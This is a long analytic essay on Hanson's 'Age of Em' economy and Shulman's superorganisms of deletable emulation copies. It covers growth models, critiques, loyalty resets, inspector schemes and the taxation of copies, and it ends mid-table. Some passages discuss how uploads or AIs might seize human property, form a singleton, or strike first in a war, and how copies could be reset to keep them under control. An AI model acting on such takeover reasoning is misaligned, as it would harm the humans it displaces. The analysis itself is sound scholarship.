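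Tightly packed computers produce a lot of heat, so Hanson expects branching cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of a city. The pipes might carry in a slurry of ice, which absorbs heat as it melts, and carry out water close to boiling. Hanson guessed in his 2012 talk that about a fifth of the work would need physical bodies. Small limbs can move back and forth faster than large ones, so a body that felt natural to an em running at a thousand times human speed would be about a millimetre tall.

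Speed would also mark social class. Faster ems need more hardware and better locations. They have more time to think before they answer, so they tend to win arguments. They also make good managers. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three levels contain 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One em running 21 times faster could do all their jobs. Ems who work or socialise together need similar speeds, so Hanson expects them to settle into distinct groups, each about eight times faster than the one below it.

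### A few hundred people, copied

An employer who can copy anyone will copy the best worker available. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, each descended from one person. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he said instead that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. With so few originals, everyone would know what to expect of a "John" before meeting a particular copy. Members of a clan would trust one another more than identical twins do, so clans could borrow money, bargain over wages and accept legal responsibility as units.

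Training would also change, because a firm could put many ems through a course and copy the one that did best. Firms would therefore want trainees to vary widely but finished workers to vary little. They would need very few children, and most workers would have a subjective age of fifty or more, because firms would copy people at their most productive age.

Hanson expects short-lived copies called spurs to do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires when its task is done. Because a spur needs little sleep or leisure, its work costs a half to a third as much, but whatever it learns is lost if it ends.

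In the 2012 talk, Hanson gave the example of a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. The survivor remembers a life of two-hour working days. But the copies together work 2,000 hours a day and have 22 hours off, so about 99 per cent of the time they live through is work.

An em can also use spurs to try to convince another em of something without revealing the evidence. Each sends a spur into a sealed computer, where the first em's spur shows the other all the evidence. Only a yes or no comes out, and both spurs end. The second em learns whether it would have agreed, but not why.

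Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams so that copies needn't lose their friends. Team members would work and socialise together, and would end or retire together.

### Retired ems and retired humans

Hanson expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, so that after a subjective century or so an em can't compete with younger ones. It could then retire cheaply by running more slowly. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, its hardware costs 10 cents a year, which 1 per cent interest on its savings would pay for indefinitely.

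Ems who retire to a slower speed would experience little retirement before the era ends, because Hanson expects it to last only a year or two. A worker who slows from a thousand times human speed to human speed would experience only that year or two, and one who slows to a thousandth of human speed would experience less than a day. Slow retirees would therefore depend on whatever comes after the ems.

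Biological humans could hardly earn wages, except perhaps by serving one another, so they would live on shares, land and other property. If a person's investments doubled every month with the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But Hanson accepts, in a passage that Caplan quotes, that somebody with no property, charity or government support would probably starve. Humans' share of all wealth would shrink, because they would invest less well than ems and spend more of their returns.

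The ems might take that wealth. Hanson hopes they would not, for the same reasons that workers today don't rob pensioners. Doing so would threaten laws that protect everyone, and many workers have ties to retired people. Caplan replied on Econlib that ems pass through many generations in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the yearly risk would be 18 per cent, which is still alarming. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

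### Why the economy might double every month

The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double, while Hanson assumes the em economy would take one month. He argues that factories can already make machines quickly, but nobody can make workers quickly, so extra machines soon run short of people to operate them. Ems would remove that limit, because factories could make the hardware for workers as fast as they make other equipment. Hanson says the ems' speed of thought should add little to growth by comparison.

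His first estimate comes from manufacturing. Machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own. A 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in about five weeks. These examples suggest that machine tools need not prevent monthly doubling. But an economy also has to reproduce its mines, power stations and chip factories, and the slowest could hold back the rest. Chip factories now take years to build, and ems would depend on them more than on anything else.

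The second estimate comes from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. It treated history as a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, and included the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
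| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next speed-up resembled one of the three earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is misleadingly precise, because only two of the three were changes from one kind of economy to another, and the 6.3-year doubling time it starts from comes from the fitted curve rather than observed growth. Starting from the observed doubling time of fifteen years would give three to five weeks. When Hanson fitted the same data with a different formula, he got doubling times from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years.

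Hanson also tested both formulas using only the data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold from 1900 to 2000. The formula with the wide range predicted 35-fold growth, while the one he preferred, which gives the estimate in weeks, predicted 22-fold.

The forecast has also changed. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Nonlinear Think* (Kling, 2004), it was seven to sixteen days. The underlying data are poor, since most of the figures are guesses about ancient populations. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of long-run growth says the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal debate. The history shows that growth has sped up enormously before, which is a reason not to dismiss another jump, but it can't show that emulations would cause one.

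### What the formal model gives

The model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which the discussion of wages used above, doesn't rely on these ancient figures. Let g be the growth rate of output, a the rate at which general technology improves, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. As before, α, β and γ are the shares for labour, other capital and computers. While only humans can do human jobs,

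g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machines can do all of them,

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets a at 1 per cent a year and h at 1.5 per cent, and has computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the results are

before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / 0.48 = 4.3 per cent a year

after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 = 45 per cent a year

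The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The numerator of the fraction grows fivefold because the labour supply now depends on computers that get cheaper every year, rather than on slow human population growth. The denominator halves because investors can now turn output into more workers.

The model is a poor basis for any particular doubling time because its results change greatly with its assumptions. If a fifth of labour's contribution must still come from humans, the doubling time is 27 months. If the three shares are each 20 per cent larger, it is under six months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Reducing human labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 in that version cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit.

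None of the steady results comes close to a doubling time of one month. Computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks to produce that rate with the main equation and the other values unchanged. Hanson suggested in his 2012 talk that prices might fall faster in a faster-growing economy, since engineers learn by making more computers. But the model also assumes that investors can build new capital instantly and that it never wears out, and both assumptions matter more as growth speeds up. The model supports roughly tenfold faster growth if machines can do nearly all work. The monthly figure is based mainly on the machine shops and the historical pattern.

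### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. He expects zoning laws, scarce resources and jobs that ems do badly to slow growth. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He added that obstacles delayed those jumps but did not prevent them, and that a city that removed the obstacles to an em economy might soon dominate the world.

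In *The Age of Em* on Bet On It, Caplan answered that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an ever-faster series of obstacles. He wrote that even if ems arrived, one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of such growth. Ems could overcome some of these obstacles faster. Running at a thousand times human speed, they could settle in about a day a planning dispute that takes human officials three years, but concrete would take as long to harden as it does now.

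Energy would be a bottleneck. People use about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled monthly would need all that sunlight after 13 months. Hanson expects ems to use reversible computers, which waste far less energy, but each halving of energy per unit of output would add only one month. Growth at that pace could hardly last even the two years he allows for the era, unless ems drew energy from beyond Earth or output shifted to things that need very little energy.

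Caplan is less convincing when he writes in a second Econlib post that the economy will never double in even a year. Energy limits would not prevent such growth for over a decade, and in the growth model it could happen if machines replaced nearly all labour. Past growth gives little guidance because a shortage of workers has always been one of the limits on it.

### Would the workers be docile?

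Caplan complains more broadly that Hanson doesn't reason rigorously from his own premise. Hanson claims to leave aside whether ems are conscious, but he writes almost entirely about their lives and very little about those of biological humans. Caplan takes this to show that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are as human as anyone. Hanson answered that he describes ems with ordinary words for people because the alternatives would be unreadable, and that little happens to humans in so short an era. Caplan found the second answer bizarre, since on Hanson's account every human with property becomes fabulously rich within a year.

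Hanson and Caplan disagree mainly over Caplan's prediction that owners would copy robot-like people. Such workers would have little use for the clans, romance and politics that Hanson describes. Hanson thinks ems would be somewhat more submissive than today's workers but still recognisably human. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them as people.

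Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether fear would make ems work well. Hanson says threats of pain help only with routine physical labour and do not motivate the few hundred most productive people today. Caplan objects that this evidence comes from workers who can quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. One example can't show that terror motivates people better than good pay, but Caplan is right that studies of free workers are weak evidence about minds that an owner can restore from a file.

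Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that because the first scans would be fatal, volunteers would agree only if they expected owners to treat their copies well. Volunteers would therefore have a reason to demand promises of good treatment, but their copies would still need a way to enforce them.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five randomly chosen pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan judged about 80 per cent of the claims wrong. Hanson reviewed Caplan's comments and counted objections to 63 per cent of the claims, and he attributed half of those objections to Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like. Because there is no em society to check the claims against, the exercise mainly measured how much the two economists disagree.

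### Would they stay human?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, accepts much of the scenario but doubts that minds would remain as Hanson describes them. Hanson expects some ems to tweak their minds to suppress their sex drive. Alexander thinks this would happen within minutes and that many other changes would follow. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to just the brain regions that control attention, and could control an em's reward centres so that it felt pleasure only while working.

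Workers altered in this way might never want to think about anything except their task. Alexander sees this as a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which companies run by machines trade with one another and no longer serve anyone's wishes. He doubts it would matter much whether some of the machines had once been people.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human habits are more useful than they look. Breaks restore performance even in motivated workers. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities that they would miss if they stayed focused, and people who build relationships often do better at work than those who only complete tasks. He adds that Alexander, who combines a demanding job with prolific writing, is the sort of person employers would copy unchanged.

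This is a good argument against crude alterations in the early days, but it is less convincing for the whole era. If researchers think a thousand times faster than people, they have two thousand subjective years to experiment in two calendar years, with as many identical test subjects as they can afford. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex to improve much in that time, but trial and error may work without understanding, as it has for language models. The usefulness of breaks and friendships would also protect human nature only until somebody found a cheaper way to get the same benefits.

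### If engineered AI comes first

Hanson's scenario requires ems to arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. He based this partly on conversations with experienced AI researchers, who said their own fields had come only 5 to 10 per cent of the way in twenty years. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave much earlier dates, usually within fifty years, and that Hanson had relied on a few enthusiasts for his estimate that emulation was about a century away. He also noted that engineers usually build machines before they understand the biological equivalent, and gave the example of cars, which they made without first copying muscles.

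By late 2026 the evidence strongly favours Alexander. Engineered AI writes software, drafts contracts and proves new theorems. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm, and Schons's most optimistic date for emulating a human is the late 2040s. Hanson's order of events now seems to require a very long halt in AI development while work on emulation continues.

AI has not yet displaced most workers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (Imas and Trammell, 2026) notes that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is higher than at any time except 2000. This is consistent with Hanson's growth model, which predicts something similar for the early stages, when machines do a few jobs and make the remaining workers more valuable.

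The change can then come quickly. In one of his examples, the share of jobs done by machines rises from 25 to 75 per cent in four years, while output per person grows by 22 per cent a year. His equations imply that human wages fall by a quarter over that time, even though output per person more than doubles. High employment today is therefore weak evidence about what happens later.

Many of Hanson's conclusions don't depend on emulations. In his 2012 talk, he separated the conclusions that apply to any robot factories can copy from those that require human minds. The table extends this division to the book.

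| Subject | Any cheaply copied worker | Only copies of people |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train one worker, then copy it | Careers, rare childhoods and a peak age above fifty |
| Variety | A few originals do most of the work | Clans with family loyalty and familiar personalities |
| Short tasks | Copies that exist for one job | Spurs that save on sleep and accept their own ending |
| Old workers | Newer versions replace them | Slow retirement |
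| Growth | Much faster, if machines can do nearly all jobs | Little that depends on human minds |
| Biological humans | Live on property, not wages | Protection through shared memories, laws and social ties |

Language models already fit several entries in the middle column. Developers train a model once and run many copies, often for a single task, and a few models do much of the work. The growth forecast carries over only if machines can also do physical jobs. If humans still had to do the physical work, a fifth of the total in Hanson's talk, the doubling time in the growth model would be the 27 months calculated above.

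The hope that humans could live as pensioners applies less well to engineered AI. Ems would remember being human and would expect to retire themselves, so they would have reasons to protect slow, unproductive property owners. An engineered AI may have neither reason. Caplan finds this reassuring because he thinks obedient machines would leave their owners in charge, but that is true only if developers can make them reliably obedient.

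Hanson has kept presenting the scenario. In *What if cheap emulations* (2023), at a Foresight Institute workshop, he still suggested that the age of ems could begin within the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. He described long hours and subsistence wages, but no hunger, pain or disease. On a podcast listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he discussed how human brains compare with language models and old software systems. In 2026 he spoke under the book's full title at the institute's meeting in Puerto Rico (*The Age of EM*).

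In the 2023 talk he also urged people to prepare for losing their jobs to robots. In the book he advises owning assets that don't depend on wages, which would be just as useful if the robots were engineered AI.

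## Shulman's superorganisms of copies that accept deletion

Hanson's ems make contracts and sue one another because most copies still have something of their own to protect. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms and predicted that they would outcompete emulations that want to survive. In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared superorganisms to social insects and applied the argument to any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply.

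### Working from a saved moment

People get tired and bored, lose track of their work after an interruption, and have to sleep. A group of emulations could regularly save its members' states and find the one in which a member worked best. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that state, let it do the task, then delete it and run a fresh copy on the same hardware. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

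Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation works eight hours a day and averages 70 per cent of its best performance, so that it does the equivalent of 5.6 hours' work at its best. If performance falls by 0.1 per cent a minute, the rate Hanson uses, hourly restarts keep the average at 97 per cent. The same hardware then does the equivalent of 23.3 hours' work a day, about four times as much. An emulation that already works 12 hours a day at 90 per cent would only double its output, which is close to Hanson's estimate of what spurs save. In both cases, the group deletes nearly 9,000 copies a year for each emulation the hardware can run at a time.

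For longer jobs, Shulman suggested saving a new state once a copy has learned what the job requires. A lawyer might spend ten hours reading the papers for a merger, and the group could then save her state and start thirty copies from it, each to draft one clause. None of the thirty would know what the others had written, so somebody would have to make the clauses fit together.

The same method could keep copies loyal. All copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, so the group could test a few of them and use the state only if they passed. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before experience changed their values.

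At subsistence wages, a group with even a modest advantage could outbid others for the hardware they run on, as the lawyer who did twice as much work would have done. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily become the majority of an unregulated population.

### Improving a mind by trial and error

Restarting copies at their best gives a group a one-off gain. Shulman expected larger gains from experiments that build on one another. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expected most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

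Suppose a thousand teaching methods change productivity by amounts that follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of the thousand is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so it raises productivity by about 6.5 per cent. Ten such rounds would raise productivity by nearly 90 per cent. But test scores always contain some error. If random error in the scores is as large as the real differences, half of the best scorer's apparent lead is luck, and the real gain falls to 4.6 per cent a round, or 56 per cent after ten rounds.

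Enough rounds of selection could go well beyond the few small tweaks Hanson allowed, so how far emulations can be redesigned depends largely on the price of running copies. The week-long trial of a hundred copies would cost $670 million on today's chips, but less than $40,000 if upkeep fell to $20,000 a year per copy.

Some improvements would work only on the brain in which a group found them. Shulman thought this would increase the advantage of superorganisms, presumably because rivals descended from other people could not use those improvements.

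However, improving a mind this way makes its values harder to keep stable. A reset returns a copy to the template's values, but every successful experiment replaces the template. If each new template has a 2 per cent chance of carrying an unnoticed change in values, the chance of replacing the template 50 times without such a change is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A group could test each template for longer, but a rival that skipped the tests would improve sooner. Shulman warned that competition could force groups to adopt changes that raise productivity even if they also raise the risk of insanity or altered values.

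### Why anyone would agree

Shulman's explanation begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, not personal identity. Two stages of a life are connected if they have direct links, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that the person later carries out. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being ten.

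On this view, an exact copy of a person might preserve everything that matters in survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. In a 2020 survey of a broader group of philosophers, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent chose death. When asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27.5 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent chose death.

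Shulman's copies differ from the traveller in Parfit's teletransporter, who has a successor that remembers stepping into the machine. If a copy starts from a state saved at nine o'clock and is deleted an hour later, nobody remembers that hour. The next copy starts from the same saved state, so it is a sibling rather than a descendant. To accept deletion on Parfit's grounds, a copy has to care about psychologically similar siblings and regard the lost hour as Hanson's party-goer regards a forgotten evening. Few people may feel this way, but a few would be enough if their copies could fill every job.

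Other people might accept deletion even though they regard it as death. Shulman suggests that a soldier who is willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. The comparison is weaker for ordinary work, because soldiers accept a risk of death in an emergency, whereas a copy that drafts leases would have to accept certain death every hour to make leases slightly cheaper.

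Shulman also shows why an emulation that cares only about its own future might want less selfish copies. Suppose an emulation, A, is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. If B could give up $100 so that C gained $300, A would want B to do it, but a selfish B would refuse. A therefore has a reason to make B and C care about each other before they separate, perhaps with methods found in earlier experiments.

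### Who profits from a trained copy

A group that experiments on thousands of copies has to recover the cost. Suppose it spends $1 billion to produce an emulation, and each copy earns $4,000 a year more than its upkeep. With 100,000 copies at work, the group recovers its money in two and a half years. But if anyone can copy the improved emulation, people will keep copying it until wages fall and the extra $4,000 disappears. Customers then get the benefit, and nobody has a commercial reason to fund the next experiment.

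Software companies rely on patents and copyright to prevent unlicensed copying. Shulman expected piracy to be far more tempting with emulations, because labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any program does today. He also thought that punishing unlicensed reproduction by law would be ethically and practically difficult.

A superorganism could avoid part of the problem. Each of the 100,000 members carries the valuable training and could sell a copy of itself, which is how a deserter could ruin one of Hanson's clans. But a member that shares the group's aims doesn't want to sell, so the group can stop copying at the most profitable number without going to court.

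Loyalty would not stop outsiders from stealing the file. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. A loyal copy might refuse to work for a thief, but the thief could use Shulman's method on it, restarting it from the stolen file with a different story each time until it believed it was at home and began to work. Superorganisms would still need guards, encryption or laws against theft.

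### Armies, police and inspectors

A government could use copies of one tested emulation as its soldiers, officials and police. Shulman imagined billions of them, perhaps enough for one to watch each of the other residents. The government would replace them with fresh copies after short periods of work so that their opinions could not drift. Such a force could prevent people from making weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal democratic constitution. It could also maintain what he called "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

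Watching everyone this closely would take half of the country's hardware if watchers and residents ran at the same speed. A rival that used that hardware for workers instead could have twice as many. Only a government without serious rivals could easily spare so much. Hanson describes a method that needs fewer resources, in which police copies study private information and report only the crimes they find.

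Identical officials would also share weaknesses. An argument that persuaded one copy to mutiny would probably persuade others in the same state, and an enemy with a stolen copy could look for such an argument by trial and error.

Hanson's 2021 essay *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* is partly a reply to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that rulers could stay in power for tens of billions of years by keeping digital people in virtual environments that reset whenever society began to change in certain ways. Hanson argued that governments fall when people who hold a large enough share of local military power coordinate a rebellion. Totalitarian governments try to prevent this by controlling schools and news, hiding spies among the population, and watching their own officials even more closely. Shulman's copies would be most useful for that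 last task, because officials who were reset to a tested state every week would have little time to conspire.

Shulman also proposed a way for hostile governments to enforce a treaty. If two countries agreed not to develop a dangerous technology, each would contribute copies from its own superorganism to joint inspection teams, which would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every inspector on a team could check the same sensory feeds and raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent coded communication. The coalition would regularly return the inspectors to saved states, so a country could let them into secret sites without fearing that they would use what they saw to help attack it.

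These resets would make inspectors less effective. An inspector who saw half of a suspicious machine in January and the other half in June could not connect the two if she was reset in between, unless she had kept notes, and notes can contain secrets. The host country might also deceive the team by tampering with its cameras or hardware.

If the method worked, more superorganisms could join until they formed a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. Shulman thought they would want a singleton in order to escape the competition that Bostrom feared would leave only work. He added that competing colonists in space might spend almost everything they had on colonising faster, so emulations would have to form the singleton before they spread too far. Beren Millidge's talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) takes up Bostrom's worry about competition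 in the case of AIs that copy themselves.

Superorganisms therefore reduce the danger of endless competition but increase that of a singleton with bad values. Competition might also change the emulations before they ended the competition. Shulman suggested selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that they would form a singleton whose values were closer to human ones.

### A war with 90 per cent losses

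In Shulman's war example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For inhabitants who want to live, that means a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, Shulman argued, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could build new hardware with the spoils of war and quickly replace its members.

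A population that has fallen to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to recover. That takes less than four months if the economy doubles monthly, as Hanson expects, but five years at the 18-month doubling time in his growth model. If the superorganism cares only about its final share of the world's resources, and peace would give it half, then it gains on average from any strike with a better than even chance of success, ignoring losses from the delay. A citizen who cares about her own survival would have at most a 10 per cent chance of living to see the victory.

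Members of a superorganism are easier to replace than the machines they run on, though. Retaliation that killed 90 per cent of them would probably also destroy most of their computers, power stations and chip factories. Hanson expects ems to fear the destruction of war even though they need not fear death. The enemy could also threaten something the superorganism cares about, such as its archive of saved states. In Hanson's account, selection favours clans that avoid staking everything on one bet, which is another reason for caution. Shulman's example is most convincing if, as he assumes, the first strike is certain to work.

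### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that copies with identical values can still coordinate poorly. Two copies that both want their firm to succeed might order the same part twice, or back different products because they have seen different evidence. A reader of the post added that a group would gain little from shared values if those values told each member to put the individual first.

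Hanson pointed out that values are better integrated within one brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. This suggests that sharing values becomes harder as groups grow. The pattern is weaker evidence about emulations because, unlike organisms and human workers, they could be restored from saved copies.

Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that every copy could use unchanged. If values are mixed up with the rest of the mind, a copy's values may change as it adapts to a new job, and finding and correcting such changes could be expensive. Evolution and culture have also long pushed people towards loyalty to their teams, and Hanson thought that pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

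Resets also erase what copies learn, and Hanson noted that copies adapted to different tasks may be hard to combine. The best all-rounder may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Suppose a group needs five specialities that take eight years each to learn. One template would need 40 years to learn them all. Five templates could learn one each in eight years, but the group would then have to check the loyalties of five minds that had lived apart for that long. A group that accepted this compromise would look more like one of Hanson's clans.

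Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. He compared this situation to that of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them. There would be some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would cost little more.

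This is a good answer for work within one country. If a copy has agreed to run for an hour, the computer's owner can switch it off when the hour ends, even if it has changed its mind. Contracts are much less useful between hostile governments, or when a trained copy escapes to a country that won't return it. Shared loyalty helps most in these cases, though Hanson is right that it need not extend to the whole world. He accepted that copies of the same trained worker would coordinate a little better than other workers, but saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

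### Joining minds instead of deleting copies

In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai described a similar choice between contracts and common aims. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble making managers and staff serve the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he added that copies of an AI all serving one person could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. This supports Shulman's argument, though more for engineered AI than for emulations, since copies of a person would have to give up more of their own interests to serve one person.

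Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola asked in *Coalescing Minds* (2012) whether two people could become a single mind. They imagined extending the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with an artificial exocortex. Areas of the cortex send one another signals that favour some interpretations of what a person perceives over others. An exocortex might take part once it and the brain had learned to interpret each other's signals, which would probably take months or years. Engineers could then link two people's exocortices. With emulations, they could use software to connect neurons in one brain to neurons in another.

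If this worked, it would partly answer Hanson's objection about specialists. A copy that had studied tax law could share its knowledge with one that had studied medicine, without an engineer having to find the relevant synapses. The group would still need hardware for both brains, so the link would save training time but not computing power.

Sotala and Valpola compared merging minds to an alliance that neither side can betray once the merger is complete, but the danger comes beforehand. Two minds that both favour communism might discover after joining that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might also deliberately create a flawed mind and send it to join the group. They thought, as Shulman's argument implies, that emulations willing to be deleted could help solve the technical problems of merging, because engineers could try many ways of joining them and discard the failures.

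### What experiments could settle

No experiment could show whether a deleted copy has lost something that matters. Shulman and Hanson's other disagreements are mostly empirical, and researchers with cheap, working emulations could test many of them.

| Question | Experiment | Result that would favour Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly do loyalties drift? | Give copies different jobs and test them after a day, a month and a year | Drift is slow, or tests detect it reliably |
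| How much do resets cost? | Compare teams that restart weekly with teams that keep their experience | Restarted teams do better even on long projects |
| Do shared values improve coordination? | Give the same complex task to copies of one person and to strangers with good contracts | Copies do much better, and their advantage grows with the size of the group |
| Will copies accept deletion? | Ask them before copying and again just before the end | Most still agree at the end |
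| Can selection improve a mind safely? | Breed templates for productivity, then test them for other changes | Productivity rises while values stay the same |

Developers can already run the coordination test on language models, since thousands of copies can share the same weights. The result would be weak evidence about copies of a person, who would all remember the same home and family and might disagree about which of them should go back.

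## The debate over permitting, taxing or banning copies

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called the economy described in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson found the passage in 2006 and objected on a transhumanist mailing list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange in 2007. Much of the exchange was about whether Hanson had recommended the future he predicted. Hanson said he had only described what would happen with little regulation, which is where economists usually begin. Hughes remained sceptical, because Hanson had also written that almost everyone could gain if governments allowed copying.

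Hughes wanted governments to slow the change, limit copying and guarantee everyone a basic income. He suggested laws to ban loyalty drugs, cap the working week at 50 hours and reserve at least 30 per cent of each upload's computing time for its own enrichment. For a copy that would otherwise work all the time, the last rule would raise the hardware cost of an hour's work by 43 per cent.

Hanson kept asking whom Hughes would take money from and whom he would give it to. A clan of a million copies who own $1,000 each is very poor if its members are counted separately, but has a billion dollars if they are counted together. A biological human might earn far more than any of them and still be closer to starving, because food and housing cost more than a copy's upkeep. Hughes first answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", but later agreed that deciding how to count a clan was a serious problem.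 Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, since they soon diverge.

They also disagreed about people who do not exist yet. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying would wrong nobody. Hanson thought it good to create someone whose life is worth living. He therefore saw a serious objection, though not necessarily a decisive one, to a law that kept wages high by preventing most uploads from existing.

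### Owning a share of the gains

Hanson's case for permitting copies depends on who owns the new wealth. In his 1994 essay, he argued that copying would raise the total value of land, companies and labour even as wages fell. People who owned a bit of everything, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer.

How well this works for each person depends on how much of their income already comes from investments. The table assumes that wages fall to zero immediately and that investment income grows as fast as the economy, which doubles every 18 months as in Hanson's growth model.

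| Share of income from investments | Growth needed to replace the lost wages | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.5 years |
| 30% | 3.3-fold | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 20-fold | 6.5 years |
| None | No growth is enough | Never |

Hanson suggested that people could trade part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. They would have to do so early, because once investors expected uploads, nobody would pay much for wages that were about to disappear. Somebody in the third row would have to live on very little for six and a half years, and would probably sell the shares long before they paid off. The trade would also do little for the billions of people who, as Hughes pointed out, live on a few dollars a day and have little future income to trade. Hughes asked whether Hanson would give fund shares to everyone, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and said he would welcome that.

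Shares also protect people only while uploads respect property. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, predicts in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that very clever uploads would find a way to take all the income, leaving biological humans to depend on their charity.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest agreeing in advance on a guaranteed share. In one of their examples, humans receive 0.01 per cent of all resources and digital minds get the rest. They think most humans would find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so large. But they warn that a universal basic income requires limits on reproduction. A fund that pays $10,000 a year to each of 100 million people could pay only $10 each if copying raised the number of claimants to 100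 billion.

### What a tax on copies could pay for

If voters insisted on action, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to those who lost out. In the earlier example, 10,000 lawyers earned $200,000 each before copying began, a copy's upkeep is $20,000, and demand has an elasticity of 1.5. A yearly tax on each copy keeps wages above $20,000, because nobody makes a copy that can't cover both its upkeep and its tax.

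| Tax per copy | Wage | Copies | Revenue | Original lawyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 306,000 | None | $1.80 billion |
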